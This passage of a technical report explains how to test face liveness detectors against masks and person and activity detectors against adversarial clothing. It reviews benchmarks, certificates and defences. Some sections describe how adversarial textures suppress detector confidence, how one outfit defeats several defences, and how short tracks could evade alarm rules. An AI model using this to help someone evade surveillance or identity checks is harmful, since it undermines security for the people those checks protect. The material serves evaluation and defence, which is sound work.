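Each "best" column combines results from more than one algorithm. The algorithm that caught every silicone mask in the impersonation test missed at least 42% of type 7 attacks. Accuracy also dropped quickly below first place, especially for evasion. The tenth-best algorithm at detecting impersonation missed 6% of silicone masks, while the tenth-best at detecting evasion missed 68% of the same images.

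Rankings can also depend heavily on the threshold. One algorithm had the best evasion result for silicone masks at the stricter setting, where it missed 1% of masks and rejected only 1.4% of genuine images. At a BPCER of 1% it was not among the ten best, so it must have missed at least 68% of the masks. A likely reason is that slightly more than 1% of genuine images shared its highest score, so it could get BPCER below 1% only by accepting almost every image. A buyer should therefore ask for the whole curve of APCER against BPCER, or at least several points near the intended setting.

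At a fixed threshold, false rejections varied by race and sex for many algorithms, but no group did worse across all of them.

NIST also had 538 genuine and 209 attack videos, compressed with H.264 and typically 25 seconds long, each with a still from the same session. Of the ten algorithms with the best results on impersonation videos, seven missed fewer attacks on video than on stills, and one missed more. One algorithm's miss rate fell from 9% on stills to 3% on video. For evasion, the best algorithm's miss rate fell from 11% to 4%, but the rate rose for three of the top ten, in one case from 68% to 81%.

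These comparisons probably make video look slightly better than it is, because they cover the algorithms that did best on it. The samples were also small. Only 79 of the attack videos counted towards impersonation, so a drop from 5% to 3% is a difference of about two attacks. Compression may have limited the gains from video, but NIST had no uncompressed versions for comparison.

Adding the algorithms' scores together helped more consistently. The combined score matched or beat the best single algorithm on every impersonation attack and on eight of the ten evasion rows in the table. This works when the algorithms make different mistakes, because one score that strongly indicates a spoof can outweigh others that weakly indicate none.

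Combining algorithms can also do worse than using the best one alone. For type 5, one of the four algorithms missed no attacks on its own, while each of the others missed at least a third, and the combination missed 4%. Ngan and colleagues also chose the four from the strongest performers in the same test, so the gains would probably be smaller on new attacks. The four impersonation algorithms would take about 11 seconds per image if they ran one after another on NIST's server, and a buyer would have to license all of them.

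### Zero misses in a small sample

As mentioned earlier, a detector that caught all ten of NIST's silicone-mask videos could still have a true miss rate of up to 26%. That limit comes from a short calculation. If a detector's true miss rate is p, it catches n independent attacks in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the miss rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

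p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten videos, 0.05^(1/10) is about 0.74, and subtracting that from 1 gives the 26%. A detector that lets through a quarter of all silicone masks would still get a perfect score in about one in 20 such tests. For zero misses in NIST's 207 silicone-mask stills, the limit is 1.4%. Dividing 3 by the number of attacks gives nearly the same limit for large samples. To show a miss rate below 1%, a tester needs 299 attacks with no misses, or about 470 with one miss.

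The published margin of error can hide this uncertainty. NIST lists the perfect result on silicone stills as "0 ± 0" because it estimated the margin by repeatedly drawing new samples from the results. If the results contain no misses, none of the new samples can contain any.

Even 1.4% may be too optimistic. The formula assumes that the attacks are independent, but several pictures of one mask on one wearer tend to succeed or fail together. NIST's tables count images, not masks. If the 207 images showed 20 masks, for example, the limit for a new mask could be closer to 14%. The formula also assumes choosing the algorithm before seeing its score, but the best score among 82 algorithms is probably partly due to luck.

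### Masks that detectors had not trained on

Attackers can use a type of mask that no detector has been trained on. Manasa and colleagues tested this kind of attack with printed nylon masks. They used an iPhone to record 100 genuine people and 28 masks on 25 wearers and three mannequins, collecting 3,760 genuine images and 51,218 attack images. They recorded genuine users and masks worn over the face with the same front camera, so camera differences can't explain the results for those masks.

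They tested five research detectors trained on older datasets of ordinary spoofs. Each detector had four versions, each trained on a different three of the four datasets. The table gives the averages for masks worn over a person's face, with the standard deviation across the four versions. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where APCER and BPCER are equal.

| Detector | Equal error rate | BPCER when 5% of masks pass |
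|---|---|---|
| CF (separates causes of spoofing from coincidences) | 1.95% ± 0.94 | 1.94% ± 0.51 |
| DGUA (looks for features shared across datasets) | 3.39% ± 2.77 | 3.41% ± 2.83 |
| FLIP (trained with text descriptions) | 9.07% ± 2.31 | 10.41% ± 3.12 |
| LMFD (splits the image into coarse and fine detail) | 12.57% ± 0.91 | 16.52% ± 2.95 |
| GACD (aligns learning across datasets) | 17.41% ± 20.82 | 32.62% ± 37.83 |

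The best two results are encouraging, since neither detector had trained on such masks. But the last row is more useful to a tester. Its four error rates have an average of 17.41% and a standard deviation of 20.82, so at least one must be above 40%. Three versions at about 7% and one at about 49%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, would fit. The average is therefore probably not close to the error rate of any one version. Swapping one training dataset for another seems to have turned a mediocre detector into a useless one, and a buyer who saw only one version's result would have no warning of this. A vendor who retrains a product should repeat the tests on unfamiliar masks each time, even if the code hasn't changed.

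The number of images also overstates how much the test covers. Manasa and colleagues took five frames from each one- or two-second video, and all 28 masks came from the same maker. The results therefore provide a fair amount of evidence about that maker's masks but much weaker evidence about printed fabric in general. The equal error rate also slightly understates the error to expect in use, because its threshold comes from the test data, while a real service has to set its threshold before anyone presents a new mask.

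Mannequins are convenient for testing but a poor substitute for people. CF's equal error rate was 1.95% on human wearers and 6.66% on mannequins, while FLIP's was 9.07% and 15.67%. Testing on mannequins alone would have made DGUA look better than CF. Manasa and colleagues did not check whether the masks could pass face matching, so their figures don't measure how often impersonation would succeed.

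### The Remote Identity Validation Rally

The US Department of Homeland Security tests commercial products in conditions closer to a real identity check. Its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, whose results were published in 2026, tested 12 passive spoof detectors and six active ones, which ask the user to do something or respond to a signal. According to Paravision (2026), a vendor that took part, the test involved 645 volunteers, three phone models and three classes of attack. Class A covered printouts and screens, class B masks and cut-out photographs, and class C more expensive methods or specialised equipment.

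Biometric Update reports that eight of the 12 passive systems rejected few enough genuine users to meet the DHS threshold, but only one of the 12 stopped enough attacks. Of the six active systems, two met the threshold for genuine users and three met the one for attacks. If both kinds of system were equally good at stopping attacks, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that active systems are better at it.

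The leading systems made different trade-offs. The last column applies their error rates to a service with 9,900 genuine sessions and 100 attacks:

| System | APCER | BPCER | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive P9 (Paravision) | 1.7% | under 0.5% | under 50 |
| Active A5 | 3.3% | 4.8% | 475 |
| Active A2 | 0% | 6% | 594 |

Choosing A2 over P9 would stop about two more attacks and turn away about 540 more customers. P9 took 2.3 seconds and A5 took 23. A2 stopped every attack, so Paravision's claim that its product is more secure than the best active system is true only if A5 counts as the best. Paravision also puts the next-best passive system's APCER at eight times its own, or roughly 14%, so one excellent passive product is no reason to trust passive products in general.

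These results don't show how well any of the systems detects masks. An APCER of 1.7% covers all three classes together, so the misses could all be masks or all be printed photographs. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that in the 2024 forerunner of the Rally, two active and two passive systems stopped every attack, but one system failed on 88% of screens and printouts. Error rates also varied significantly between phones. A buyer should therefore ask for the figures by class and by phone.

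DHS published the 2025 results under aliases and let vendors choose whether to reveal theirs, so the public is more likely to learn which vendors did well than which did badly. A buyer can ask any vendor that took part for its alias. Singal (2026) reports in *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* that DHS plans to name the products in the third Rally, after a second Rally with tougher datasets.

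### LivDet-Face

LivDet-Face, an academic competition, publishes more detail on individual kinds of mask. In the 2024 round, Igene, Hossain and colleagues tested nine algorithms on images and seven on videos (*Face Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Face)*, 2024). They announced the decision threshold in advance and kept secret two of the nine attack types, including high-quality rigid masks.

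The best image algorithm rejected 1.34% of genuine faces. It caught every silicone mask and low-quality rigid mask, and missed 3.6% of high-quality rigid masks. It did worse on faces projected onto a flat surface, missing 35% of them. Another algorithm also caught every silicone mask, but it rejected 98% of genuine faces, so its result is almost no evidence that it can tell a mask from a real face.

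The competition also shows that an average can hide a failure on masks. One video entry, which relied on detecting a pulse, missed 59% of silicone masks, yet its average APCER was 2.01%. The average weights each attack type by its number of samples, and silicone masks made up about 1% of the attack videos.

The 2026 round tested 19 image algorithms, 11 video algorithms and one complete system on ten attack types, according to Incode (2026), which won the video category. The organisers, who included Clarkson University, added a rigid mask with skin-tone make-up. Incode reports an average error of 4.74%, against 8.94% for the runner-up. The competition has traditionally averaged APCER and BPCER, so 4.74% could mean missing 9.5% of attacks and rejecting no genuine users, or the reverse. The attacks have changed since 2024, so this figure can't be compared directly with that year's winning score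 of 4.13%. Mitek (2026), which took the top three places in the image category, gives no error rates in its announcement.

### Comparing the defences

Software that generalises to new masks is the cheapest defence to deploy, because it works with the cameras people already have. Developers commonly train the detector on several datasets and add a second network that predicts which dataset each picture came from. They train the detector to make those predictions fail, so that it discards features specific to one camera or room. Another approach is to train only on genuine faces and treat anything unusual as an attack. This needs no examples of masks, but it may also reject genuine users who look unusual because of poor light or a bandage. The nylon results show that training for generalisation can work very well or fail badly. Testers can measure generalisation by leaving one class of mask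 out of training at a time and testing on that class.

Combining several detectors reduces dependence on any one of them, and NIST's results make it the best-supported improvement for passive systems. The detectors should have different weaknesses, because networks trained on the same data may all miss the same new mask.

Extra sensors record evidence that an ordinary camera doesn't. A depth sensor easily detects a flat photograph, but a rigid mask has realistic depth, and printed fabric takes the shape of the wearer's face. Near-infrared light can help because mask materials may reflect it differently from skin. A thermal camera can detect the heat pattern of a face. Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues point out that systems with special hardware tend to detect attacks well but are expensive and not widely available. They suit a border gate better than a banking app that has to run on any phone.

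Little public evidence exists on how well such sensors detect masks. The only complete system in LivDet-Face 2024 combined colour, depth and thermal cameras and made its main decision from the thermal image. It accepted all 33 genuine presentations and caught all five silicone masks, but missed 5 of 37 rigid ones. Igene and colleagues attribute those misses to the masks being at body temperature, so a test that uses only cold masks would overstate how well a thermal system works. The samples are too small for firm conclusions, since by the formula above, catching five out of five silicone masks is compatible with a miss rate of up to 45%.

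Active challenges require a response that a recording or photograph can't easily supply. *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) describes apps that ask users to perform facial actions or that change the colour of the screen. A person in a mask can turn their head on request, so that action is little use for detecting masks. A change of expression is more useful against a rigid mask, which can't move with the face beneath it, but less useful against a silicone or fabric one.

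Results on digital fakes don't show which challenges work on masks. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) tested random gestures against real-time face swaps in 108 live sessions and found that a challenge sometimes gave little or no benefit. A hand passing in front of the face, for example, might disrupt a digital swap but would leave a physical mask unchanged. Challenges also take time, and some people find them difficult. Paravision, which has a commercial interest in passive systems, reports that DHS found higher error rates among older users for some active products.

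A remote service should probably start with a passive system that performs well on several classes of mask, and use an active check only for high-risk transactions or uncertain scores, so that most customers avoid the delay. It should also limit repeated attempts, because if each attempt had an independent 1.7% chance of success, an attacker with 50 attempts would get through more than half the time. A staffed or fixed site can add a depth or infrared sensor, and a guard may notice a mask that the software misses.

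### What a certificate shows

Vendors often advertise a certificate or letter of conformity with ISO/IEC 30107-3, the part of the international standard that covers testing and reporting. Such a document shows that a laboratory tested a particular product and reported the results as the standard requires. This is useful because the laboratory is independent and must count errors separately for each species of attack. But the standard sets no maximum error rate, so any pass mark comes from the laboratory or another certification scheme.

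Laboratories usually group attacks into levels by the cost and skill they require, and a pass at a low level may cover only printed photographs and screens. The growing number of low-level tests may give the impression that liveness detection has become a commodity, according to Biometric Update's *FaceTec reveals success in advanced biometric PAD, IAD tests by BixeLab, Ingenium*. Level numbers from different schemes may not be equivalent, so a buyer should compare the attacks each test used.

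Even a perfect result is uncertain when the sample is small. Suppose a laboratory tries each of 15 masks ten times and the detector catches every one. If all 150 attempts are independent, the true miss rate could be as high as 2%. If the ten attempts with each mask always succeed or fail together, the test amounts to only 15 attempts, and the true miss rate could be as high as 18%.

A certificate may also reveal little about how many customers the product will reject. Howard and colleagues tested nine products whose vendors all claimed to detect highly sophisticated attacks. When staff guided the volunteers in office light, seven products kept BPCER below 3%. When an app took the pictures automatically, also in good light, only four did. A laboratory with helpful staff and a good phone could easily miss that difference.

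Nor does a certificate for presentation attacks cover injected video or show how well the product matches faces. It applies to the version that the laboratory tested, and vendors may update their models many times afterwards. Before relying on one, a buyer should ask for the full test report and check the following:

- the product version, phone models and decision threshold
- the classes of mask, with the number of different masks and wearers in each
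- APCER for each species and BPCER at the same threshold
- how the laboratory counted attempts that produced no answer
- what the vendor has changed since the test, and whether anyone has repeated it

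## Testing person and activity detection against clothing

Person detectors and activity recognisers use the whole body, so clothing can affect them even when the face is bare. Most research on this concerns adversarial clothing, which is printed with a texture optimised to make a detector miss the wearer. To judge those results, a tester first needs to know how often ordinary coats, bags and obstacles cause errors.

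### Coats, bags and changes of outfit

The most detailed measurements of how ordinary clothing affects recognition come from gait recognition, which identifies people by how they walk. The software compares a new video with stored ones and ranks the stored people by similarity. Accuracy is the share of searches that rank the right person first. Identifying a person is much harder than detecting one, so these error rates don't apply to person detectors. But they show which clothes disturb the body's outline and movement, which activity recognisers also use.

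*MHRGait* (2026) gives results for eight conditions on SUSTech1K, a dataset of 1,050 people. It compares DeepGaitV2, which uses only the walker's outline, with MHRGait++, which adds estimates of how the body and hand joints bend.

| Condition | Outline only | Outline and joints |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Bag | 84.1% | 92.0% |
| Carrying something | 81.3% | 89.8% |
| Umbrella | 86.1% | 92.4% |
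| Uniform | 84.8% | 92.7% |
| Partly hidden | 88.5% | 96.5% |
| Changed clothing | 53.4% | 71.8% |
| Night | 28.8% | 57.2% |

Bags and umbrellas made little difference, while changed clothing lowered the two models' scores by 34 and 22 points. Darkness lowered them more than any clothing did, so a tester who filmed coats in the evening and T-shirts at noon would mistake the effect of poor light for an effect of the coats. Both models did slightly better on partly hidden walkers than on normal ones. Either the obstacles covered very little or those recordings were easier in some other way, so an occlusion result is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the walker was covered.

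Those models were trained on other people from the same dataset, whereas *Identity World Model* (2026) tests a newer model on datasets it was not trained on. On one of them, the model identified 98.6% of walkers in normal clothes, 98.1% with a bag and 79.2% in a coat. On another, CCPG, it identified 95.8% when only a bag had changed but 39.4% after a complete change of outfit.

When trained on CCPG itself, the model reached 92.3% accuracy after a complete change of outfit. Most of its apparent robustness to clothing changes therefore depended on familiar cameras, places and styles of dress. Even the 39.4% may be slightly too high, because one small component had learned from CCPG's outfit labels.

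### Obstacles and hidden limbs

Activity recognition also suffers when part of the body is hidden. Modi, Vineet and Rawat (2024), in *On Occlusions in Video Action Detection*, tested models that name an action and draw a box around the person performing it. They pasted pictures of objects such as chairs and tables over sports and activity clips from UCF101. Models were scored out of 100 and earned credit only if they named the action correctly and their boxes followed the person closely enough.

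| Model | Nothing covered | Up to 20% covered | 20–40% covered | 40–60% covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | 54.4 | 53.6 | 35.2 | 29.5 |
| YOWO | 48.8 | 38.5 | 32.5 | 26.8 |
| VideoCapsuleNet | 75.5 | 51.5 | 42.8 | 36.9 |

All three models lost about half their score at the heaviest level of covering, but light covering affected them very differently. The percentages refer to the whole area the person moves through during the clip, so they don't show how much of the body was hidden at any moment. The clips also had objects pasted over the background. In a preliminary test, a single cat in the background lowered scores by about 30%, so hidden limbs may not have caused the whole loss.

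Training on clips with pasted objects raised a transformer-based version of VideoCapsuleNet's score on the covered clips from 67.3 to 81.6. Before that training, the same model scored only 13.1 on real YouTube videos in which people blocked one another from view. Those videos differ from UCF101 in other ways too, but the gap is a strong reason to test with real obstacles. Coats also need their own test because, unlike a pasted chair, they move with the wearer.

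The loss also depends on the activity. *OccludeNet* (2024) reports that obstacles most impaired recognition of eating, drinking and head movements, and least impaired recognition of water sports and racquet sports, because the background helps identify them. The comparison of Kinetics-400 with SSv2 suggested that compression has a similar effect. A surveillance system is therefore likely to have more trouble recognizing someone slipping an object into a pocket than someone playing tennis.

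### How a texture lowers a detector's confidence

A person detector learns from labelled pictures which shapes, edges and textures tend to appear where there is a person. For each candidate box, it combines the evidence for and against a person into a total, x, and typically converts the total into a confidence score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

The system then discards every box that scores below a threshold, say 0.5. Suppose a walker's head, legs and outline add up to +3, which gives a score of 0.95. An adversarial texture on the clothing contributes −4, because the detector treats it as strong evidence against a person. The total falls to −1 and the score to 0.27, so the system draws no box, although a guard looking at the same picture would see the person at once.

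If a fold hides half the texture, the texture contributes only −2. The total rises to +1 and the score to 0.73, so the detector draws the box again. Small physical changes can therefore cause the detector to find or lose a wearer from one frame to the next.

Walking bends and stretches the fabric, and turning hides part of it. Distance shrinks the texture to a few pixels. Printing loses fine detail, and sunlight or street lamps change the colours. Nguyen and colleagues add that a site may have several cameras with different lenses and resolutions, so a texture may work on only some of them. Compression can erase the texture, but it also makes people in ordinary clothes harder to detect, and only a test can show which effect is larger.

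### Results for adversarial clothing

An early test with moving people shows how much the effect can weaken outside a simulation. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, filmed people walking in a printed T-shirt next to companions in ordinary clothes. A frame counted as a success only if the detector missed the wearer and found the companion, so a frame too poor to show anyone did not count. These are the success rates against two detectors that are now old:

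| Detector | Simulation | Indoors | Outdoors | New places and people | Physical average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 74% | 64% | 47% | 59% | 57% |
| Faster R-CNN | 61% | 50% | 42% | 48% | 47% |

The paper's results show drops of 10 to 27 percentage points from simulation to physical tests, although its text gives the drop as around 10%. Simulation also didn't reliably identify the best texture. One texture scored 82% in simulation but only 51% when worn, which was lower than the texture in the table.

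Posture mattered too. The shirt succeeded against YOLOv2 in 63% of frames when the wearer ran on the spot and in 32% when the wearer sat. In simulation, textures made for one detector worked on the other only 10% to 13% of the time.

More recent garments transfer better. Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, tested complete outfits on short walks. The detector they designed the outfit against missed the wearer in 94.7% of simulated frames and 86.2% of real ones. Four other detectors missed the wearer in 63% to 84% of real frames.

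Their tables give no figures for ordinary clothing. This is a serious gap because the real cameras looked down at roughly 65 degrees, and people are harder to detect from such a steep angle. In the simulation, the wearer of the weakest rival garment went undetected in 7% of frames at 40 degrees and 52% at 70 degrees, so much of that garment's apparent success came from the viewpoint. The viewpoint may also account for some of the 86.2%.

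*AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) used camouflage as a control. In physical tests, the adversarial clothing evaded detection more than 90% of the time at most viewing angles, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. In simulation, however, the detector missed a person in a random camouflage pattern 12.8% of the time overall and 49.3% of the time from one side, which suggests that simulated people can be hard to detect whatever they wear.

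A tester can correct for this by asking what share of the otherwise successful detections the garment prevents. If m is the miss rate with the garment and c the miss rate with the control, that share is:

(m − c) ÷ (1 − c)

At a simulated distance of 3 metres, Wang and colleagues report miss rates of 95.9% with their texture and 16.8% with a random one. Corrected for the random texture's misses, their texture prevented about 95% of the detections that would otherwise have occurred. At 9 metres the miss rates were 60.8% and 32.2%, and the corrected figure was only about 42%. The uncorrected rates therefore make the texture's effect seem to weaken much less with distance than it did. The correction assumes that any frame missed with the random texture would also be missed with theirs.

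None of the detectors in these tests had special protection, but *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) tested one outfit against several defences.

### From frames to sequences

A high miss rate per frame doesn't tell an operator how often someone crosses the camera's view undetected. Suppose a detector misses the wearer in 90% of frames and a clip has 30 frames, about one second of video. If every frame were an independent trial, the chance of missing all 30 would be:

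0.9^30 ≈ 0.04, or 4%

But neighbouring frames show nearly the same pose, folds and lighting, so misses come in runs. In the extreme case, the detector misses every frame in nine clips out of ten and none in the tenth. The miss rate per frame is still 90%, but 90% of clips contain no detection. At the other extreme, the detector finds the wearer in exactly three frames of every clip, so the wearer never goes undetected. All three cases have the same miss rate per frame, so a tester has to measure detection over whole sequences.

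Zhou and colleagues did so. They recorded 48 clips of about 180 frames for their full outfit and for each of three weaker variants. The last column comes from their percentages:

| Outfit | Frames missed | Clips with no detection |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 86.2% | 19 of 48 |
| Variant 1 | 71.3% | 2 of 48 |
| Variant 2 | 61.7% | 6 of 48 |
| Variant 3 | 56.6% | 1 of 48 |

The detector missed 86.2% of frames, and in about 40% of clips it missed all 180. If frames were independent, it would practically never miss 180 in a row. For the four outfits, the 180 frames were equivalent to only four to nine independent frames for detecting the person. That range applies only to three-second walks like these, since a longer walk includes more changes of pose and angle.

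The miss rate per frame was also a poor way to rank the variants. Variant 1 went undetected in more frames than variant 2 but in fewer complete clips (2 against 6), although that difference could easily be chance. The full version succeeded in 19 of 48 clips, so its true rate could be from about 27% to 54%, and the range is wider still if clips from one location tend to succeed or fail together.

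The large number of frames in a typical study can hide this uncertainty. *Prompt-Guided Environmentally Consistent Adversarial Patch* (2024) describes a test of a printed shirt in four scenes and four postures, with 300 frames for each combination. That makes 4,800 frames but only 16 recordings, so a margin of error calculated as if the frames were independent trials would be far too narrow.

Whether a sequence of detections and misses counts as a failure depends on how the deployed system raises alarms. If one detection is enough to alert a guard, the wearer must avoid detection in every frame. The workplace system described earlier discards any track visible for less than 3.5 seconds, so a garment could defeat it by interrupting detection often enough to keep the tracks short. A tester should therefore run the detector together with the tracker and the alarm rule, and record whether an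 alarm went off.

### Missing a person and misreading an activity

An activity system can fail because it never finds the person or because it finds them and names the wrong action. The two failures need different remedies, so a test should count them separately. Suppose actors perform the same 100 fights in three kinds of clothing:

| Clothing | Person found | Fight recognised among those found | Fights recognised overall |
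|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96 | 84 (88%) | 84% |
| Long coat | 95 | 62 (65%) | 62% |
| Adversarial | 40 | 35 (88%) | 35% |

These invented results would mean that the coat interferes with recognition and the adversarial garment interferes with detection. A recogniser that processes the whole frame might still work on people wearing the adversarial garment, but not necessarily on people wearing the coat. The middle column needs careful interpretation because the people a detector finds may also be the ones whose actions are easiest to recognise.

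There is much less evidence that clothing can be designed to make a system misidentify an activity. In 2023 Nguyen and colleagues knew of only one physical attack on activity recognition, and it used a flickering lamp. Later clothing studies by Zhou and Wang measure whether detectors find the wearer, not whether a recogniser names the action correctly. Clothing can, however, interfere with matching a person between cameras. Nguyen and colleagues describe a printed pattern that reduced correct matches from 87.9% to 27.1%.

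Skeleton-based recognition systems estimate the positions of a person's joints, then classify the action from those positions alone. Test results for these systems can easily mislead. *Parts-Mamba* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) removed body parts from recorded skeletons by computer. Without the right arm, one existing model's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 12.5%. The paper's own model fell only from 90.8% to 82.7%, but it had been trained with the same body parts missing.

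Neither figure predicts the effect of a loose sleeve. The experiment replaced missing joints with zeros, whereas software that extracts joints from video usually estimates where a hidden arm is. That estimate may be wrong, but the error is of a different kind and probably less drastic. A researcher editing joint data can also move any joint at will, but a garment can change only the picture, and its effect on the estimated joints may be hard to control. Showing that clothing defeats skeleton-based recognition requires filming someone wearing it and running the complete system on the video.

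### A fair test

Each participant should wear the test garment, their own clothes as a baseline, and a control garment of the same cut with an ordinary or random print. The control separates the effect of the texture from that of a loose fit or a busy pattern. Participants follow the same route in each outfit and wear the outfits in random order, so that fading daylight doesn't always affect the same one. A companion in ordinary clothes, as in Xu's test, helps identify recordings in which the detector failed on everybody.

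The test needs **several people** of different heights and builds, because a garment folds differently on each of them. If a garment hides all three participants in a test, its true success rate among new wearers could still be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. If it hides ten out of ten, the lower limit is 74%. Extra clips of the same three people don't raise the limit. The participants should walk, turn, sit and carry things as people at the site do, at the same distances and camera angles.

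The test should include **detectors that the garment's designers did not use**. For example, success against one detector that the designer chose is weak evidence that clothing sold for privacy will work against others. A vendor could also overestimate its product's resistance, because the failure of a garment made for another detector is weak evidence that one made for the vendor's product would fail too.

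The footage should go through the deployed codec at the site's real bitrate. Xu and colleagues filmed with phones and Zhou and colleagues in full HD, so neither study shows what happens on a heavily compressed stream. Encoding footage of the test garment and the control at the same range of settings shows whether compression weakens the texture or makes everyone harder to find. If the miss rate stays at 80% with the garment but rises from 5% to 60% with the control, compression has become the main problem.

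Testers have to fix the **confidence thresholds** before the test and report them with the results. Xu and colleagues counted a person as missed below 0.7, and Zhou and colleagues below 0.3, so a wearer detected at 0.5 would count as missed in the first study but not in the second. Xu and colleagues checked that both detectors found more than 97% of people in normal clothing at 0.7.

Test results also depend on how much the detector's box must overlap the box marking the person's true position. Studies usually measure overlap by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. When Zhou and colleagues raised the minimum overlap from 0.01 to 0.5, their simulated attack success rate rose from 87.3% to 96.3% with the same clothing. A guard would hardly care about a badly placed box, so an operator should set a low minimum unless a later stage needs an accurate crop.

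The report should give these results for every outfit, broken down by wearer:

- the share of frames in which the detector missed the person
- the share of sequences with no detection, and the longest run of missed frames in each
- the share of sequences in which the system raised the right alarm
- the accuracy of activity recognition when the detector found the person
- the number of false alarms at the same thresholds

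Without the last figure, a vendor could make a product look resistant to clothing simply by lowering its confidence threshold.

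## Choosing defences against adversarial clothing

Lowering the confidence threshold is the simplest defence against adversarial clothing, and the false alarms it adds are easy to measure. Researchers have developed many other defences that change the picture or the detector. Most of these help against a printed patch from an attacker who did not know about the defence. They do much worse against a whole outfit, and worse still when the attacker has planned for them, so a site that can't tolerate missed detections also needs protection outside the detector.

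### How the software defences work

In the earlier example, a walker's head, legs and outline contributed +3 to the detector's total and the texture contributed −4, giving a total of −1 and a score of 0.27. Each kind of defence is meant to shrink the −4 while keeping most of the +3.

**Masking** software looks for suspicious regions and blurs, blanks or repaints them before the picture reaches the detector. Some methods search for unusually sharp or disorderly detail, while others use a second network trained on pictures of patches. They all depend on the pattern differing from ordinary clothing and on enough of the person remaining visible.

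The system in Han, Hu and colleagues' *Real-Time Robust Video Object Detection System Against Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2022) looks for the spot where a small patch concentrates the network's strongest early responses, then covers it and checks whether the detections change. This raised the detection rate for patched objects from 17.9% to 72.8%, while the rate for normal objects fell to 97.4%. To save time on video, the system searches only some frames and tracks the spot's movement in between. An outfit, unlike a small patch, may not produce a single spot to cover.

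**Feature clipping** caps the numbers, called features, that the detector's network computes for each position in the picture, because a patch tends to make them unusually large. Suppose the cap stops any one position from lowering the total by more than 2. A patch that contributed −4 from one position now contributes −2, so the total rises to +1 and the score to 0.73. But a larger pattern might contribute −1.5 from each of three positions without reaching the cap, which would make the total −1.5 and the score 0.18.

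**Adversarial training** adds pictures containing adversarial patterns to the training data, so that the detector learns to give those patterns less weight. It relies on future attacks resembling those in training. Too many patches in the training data could lead the detector to treat a patch as a sign of a person, so Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, put patches on about a quarter of the people in their training pictures.

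**A protective frame** is a border of computed pixels that the software adds to every picture. Developers train it together with attack patches so that it counteracts their effect on the detector. The detector stays the same, but the frame's protection also depends on which attacks the developers chose for training.

A few methods, called certified defences, come with a mathematical guarantee that holds only within stated limits, such as one patch of a known maximum size. Clothing that covers most of the body is likely to exceed those limits.

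### Results on patches

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, testing nine ordinary defences against 94 kinds of patch on 11 detectors. They measured average precision (AP), which combines how many people a detector finds with how many of its boxes are wrong, across all confidence thresholds. A perfect detector scores 100%.

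Without a defence, the average AP was 31%. The three best defences, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard, raised it to about 76%. But in each defence's worst combination of detector and attack, AP was only 56% with NutNet, 41% with PAD and 47% with NAPGuard. PAD also took about 30 seconds per image, too slow for live video, while NutNet took 71 milliseconds.

NAPGuard was the best at locating patches, but NutNet was the best at restoring the detection of people. A vendor's patch-detection rate is therefore poor evidence of how well a product protects a site. One reason is that a defence can mistake people for patches and mask them. PAD sometimes did this in tests with printed patches, so it performed worse than many of the others.

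Training on a wider variety of patches helped some defences much more than others. On one type of patch absent from the training data, retraining raised one defence, SAC, from 4% to 71%, but another, Adyolo, only from 18% to 22%. Zheng and colleagues also tested two certified defences under narrower conditions. These reached about 69% against a single patch, compared with 87% for NutNet. Zheng and colleagues left clothing for future work.

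### One outfit against nine defences

*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* first shows why results on patches may not carry over to clothing. At the usual patch size, Faster R-CNN with feature clipping kept an AP above 53%, compared with 37% for the undefended detector. When the patch's sides were 1.5 times as long, clipping gave no significant benefit against a patch designed to beat it.

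The researchers then printed and tailored several outfits. They designed one to evade the undefended detector, one to evade an adversarially trained version, and one to evade three versions at once: undefended, adversarially trained and clipped. Two people wore the outfits and turned in a circle in front of a camera. The table gives the percentage of images in which each version of Faster R-CNN missed the wearer:

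| Defence | Outfit for the undefended detector | Outfit for the adversarially trained detector | Outfit for three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 68 | 96 |
| Adversarial training | 5 | 77 | 65 |
| FNC (clips features) | 95 | 47 | 98 |
| APE (clips features in suspicious regions) | 92 | 66 | 95 |
| LGS (smooths sharp detail) | 28 | 79 | 83 |
| IDBD (filters disorderly regions) | 25 | 51 | 70 |
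| Jedi (repaints disorderly regions) | 79 | 84 | 88 |
| SAC (masks patches with a trained network) | 96 | 68 | 96 |
| NAPGuard (also uses a trained network) | 96 | 68 | 96 |
| UDF (protective frame) | 73 | 71 | 81 |

The last outfit succeeded in 96% of images against the undefended detector and in at least 64% against every defended one. SAC and NAPGuard scored exactly the same as no defence in all three columns, so they seem to have had no useful effect. Both were trained to detect patches, and an outfit doesn't have the edges of a patch.

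In simulation, SAC also cut the detector's AP from 89% to 48% when people wore harmless random patterns, presumably because it masked the clothes and much of the person with them. A site that tested SAC only on people in plain clothes would not discover this.

The physical test used images of only two people, both tall and in their twenties. All the percentages are multiples of 1/128, which suggests 128 images per outfit. By the earlier calculation for small groups of wearers, a garment that worked on both people could still fail on up to 78% of new wearers. The test also had no control garment, but the adversarially trained detector missed only 5% of images with the first outfit, so the people in that footage were not unusually hard to detect.

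The choice of detectors is a more serious limit. The physical test used only Faster R-CNN (2015), and the simulations added only FCOS (2019). The results are strong evidence that these nine defences can fail, but they don't predict how often a current commercial detector would fail.

### Attackers who know the defence

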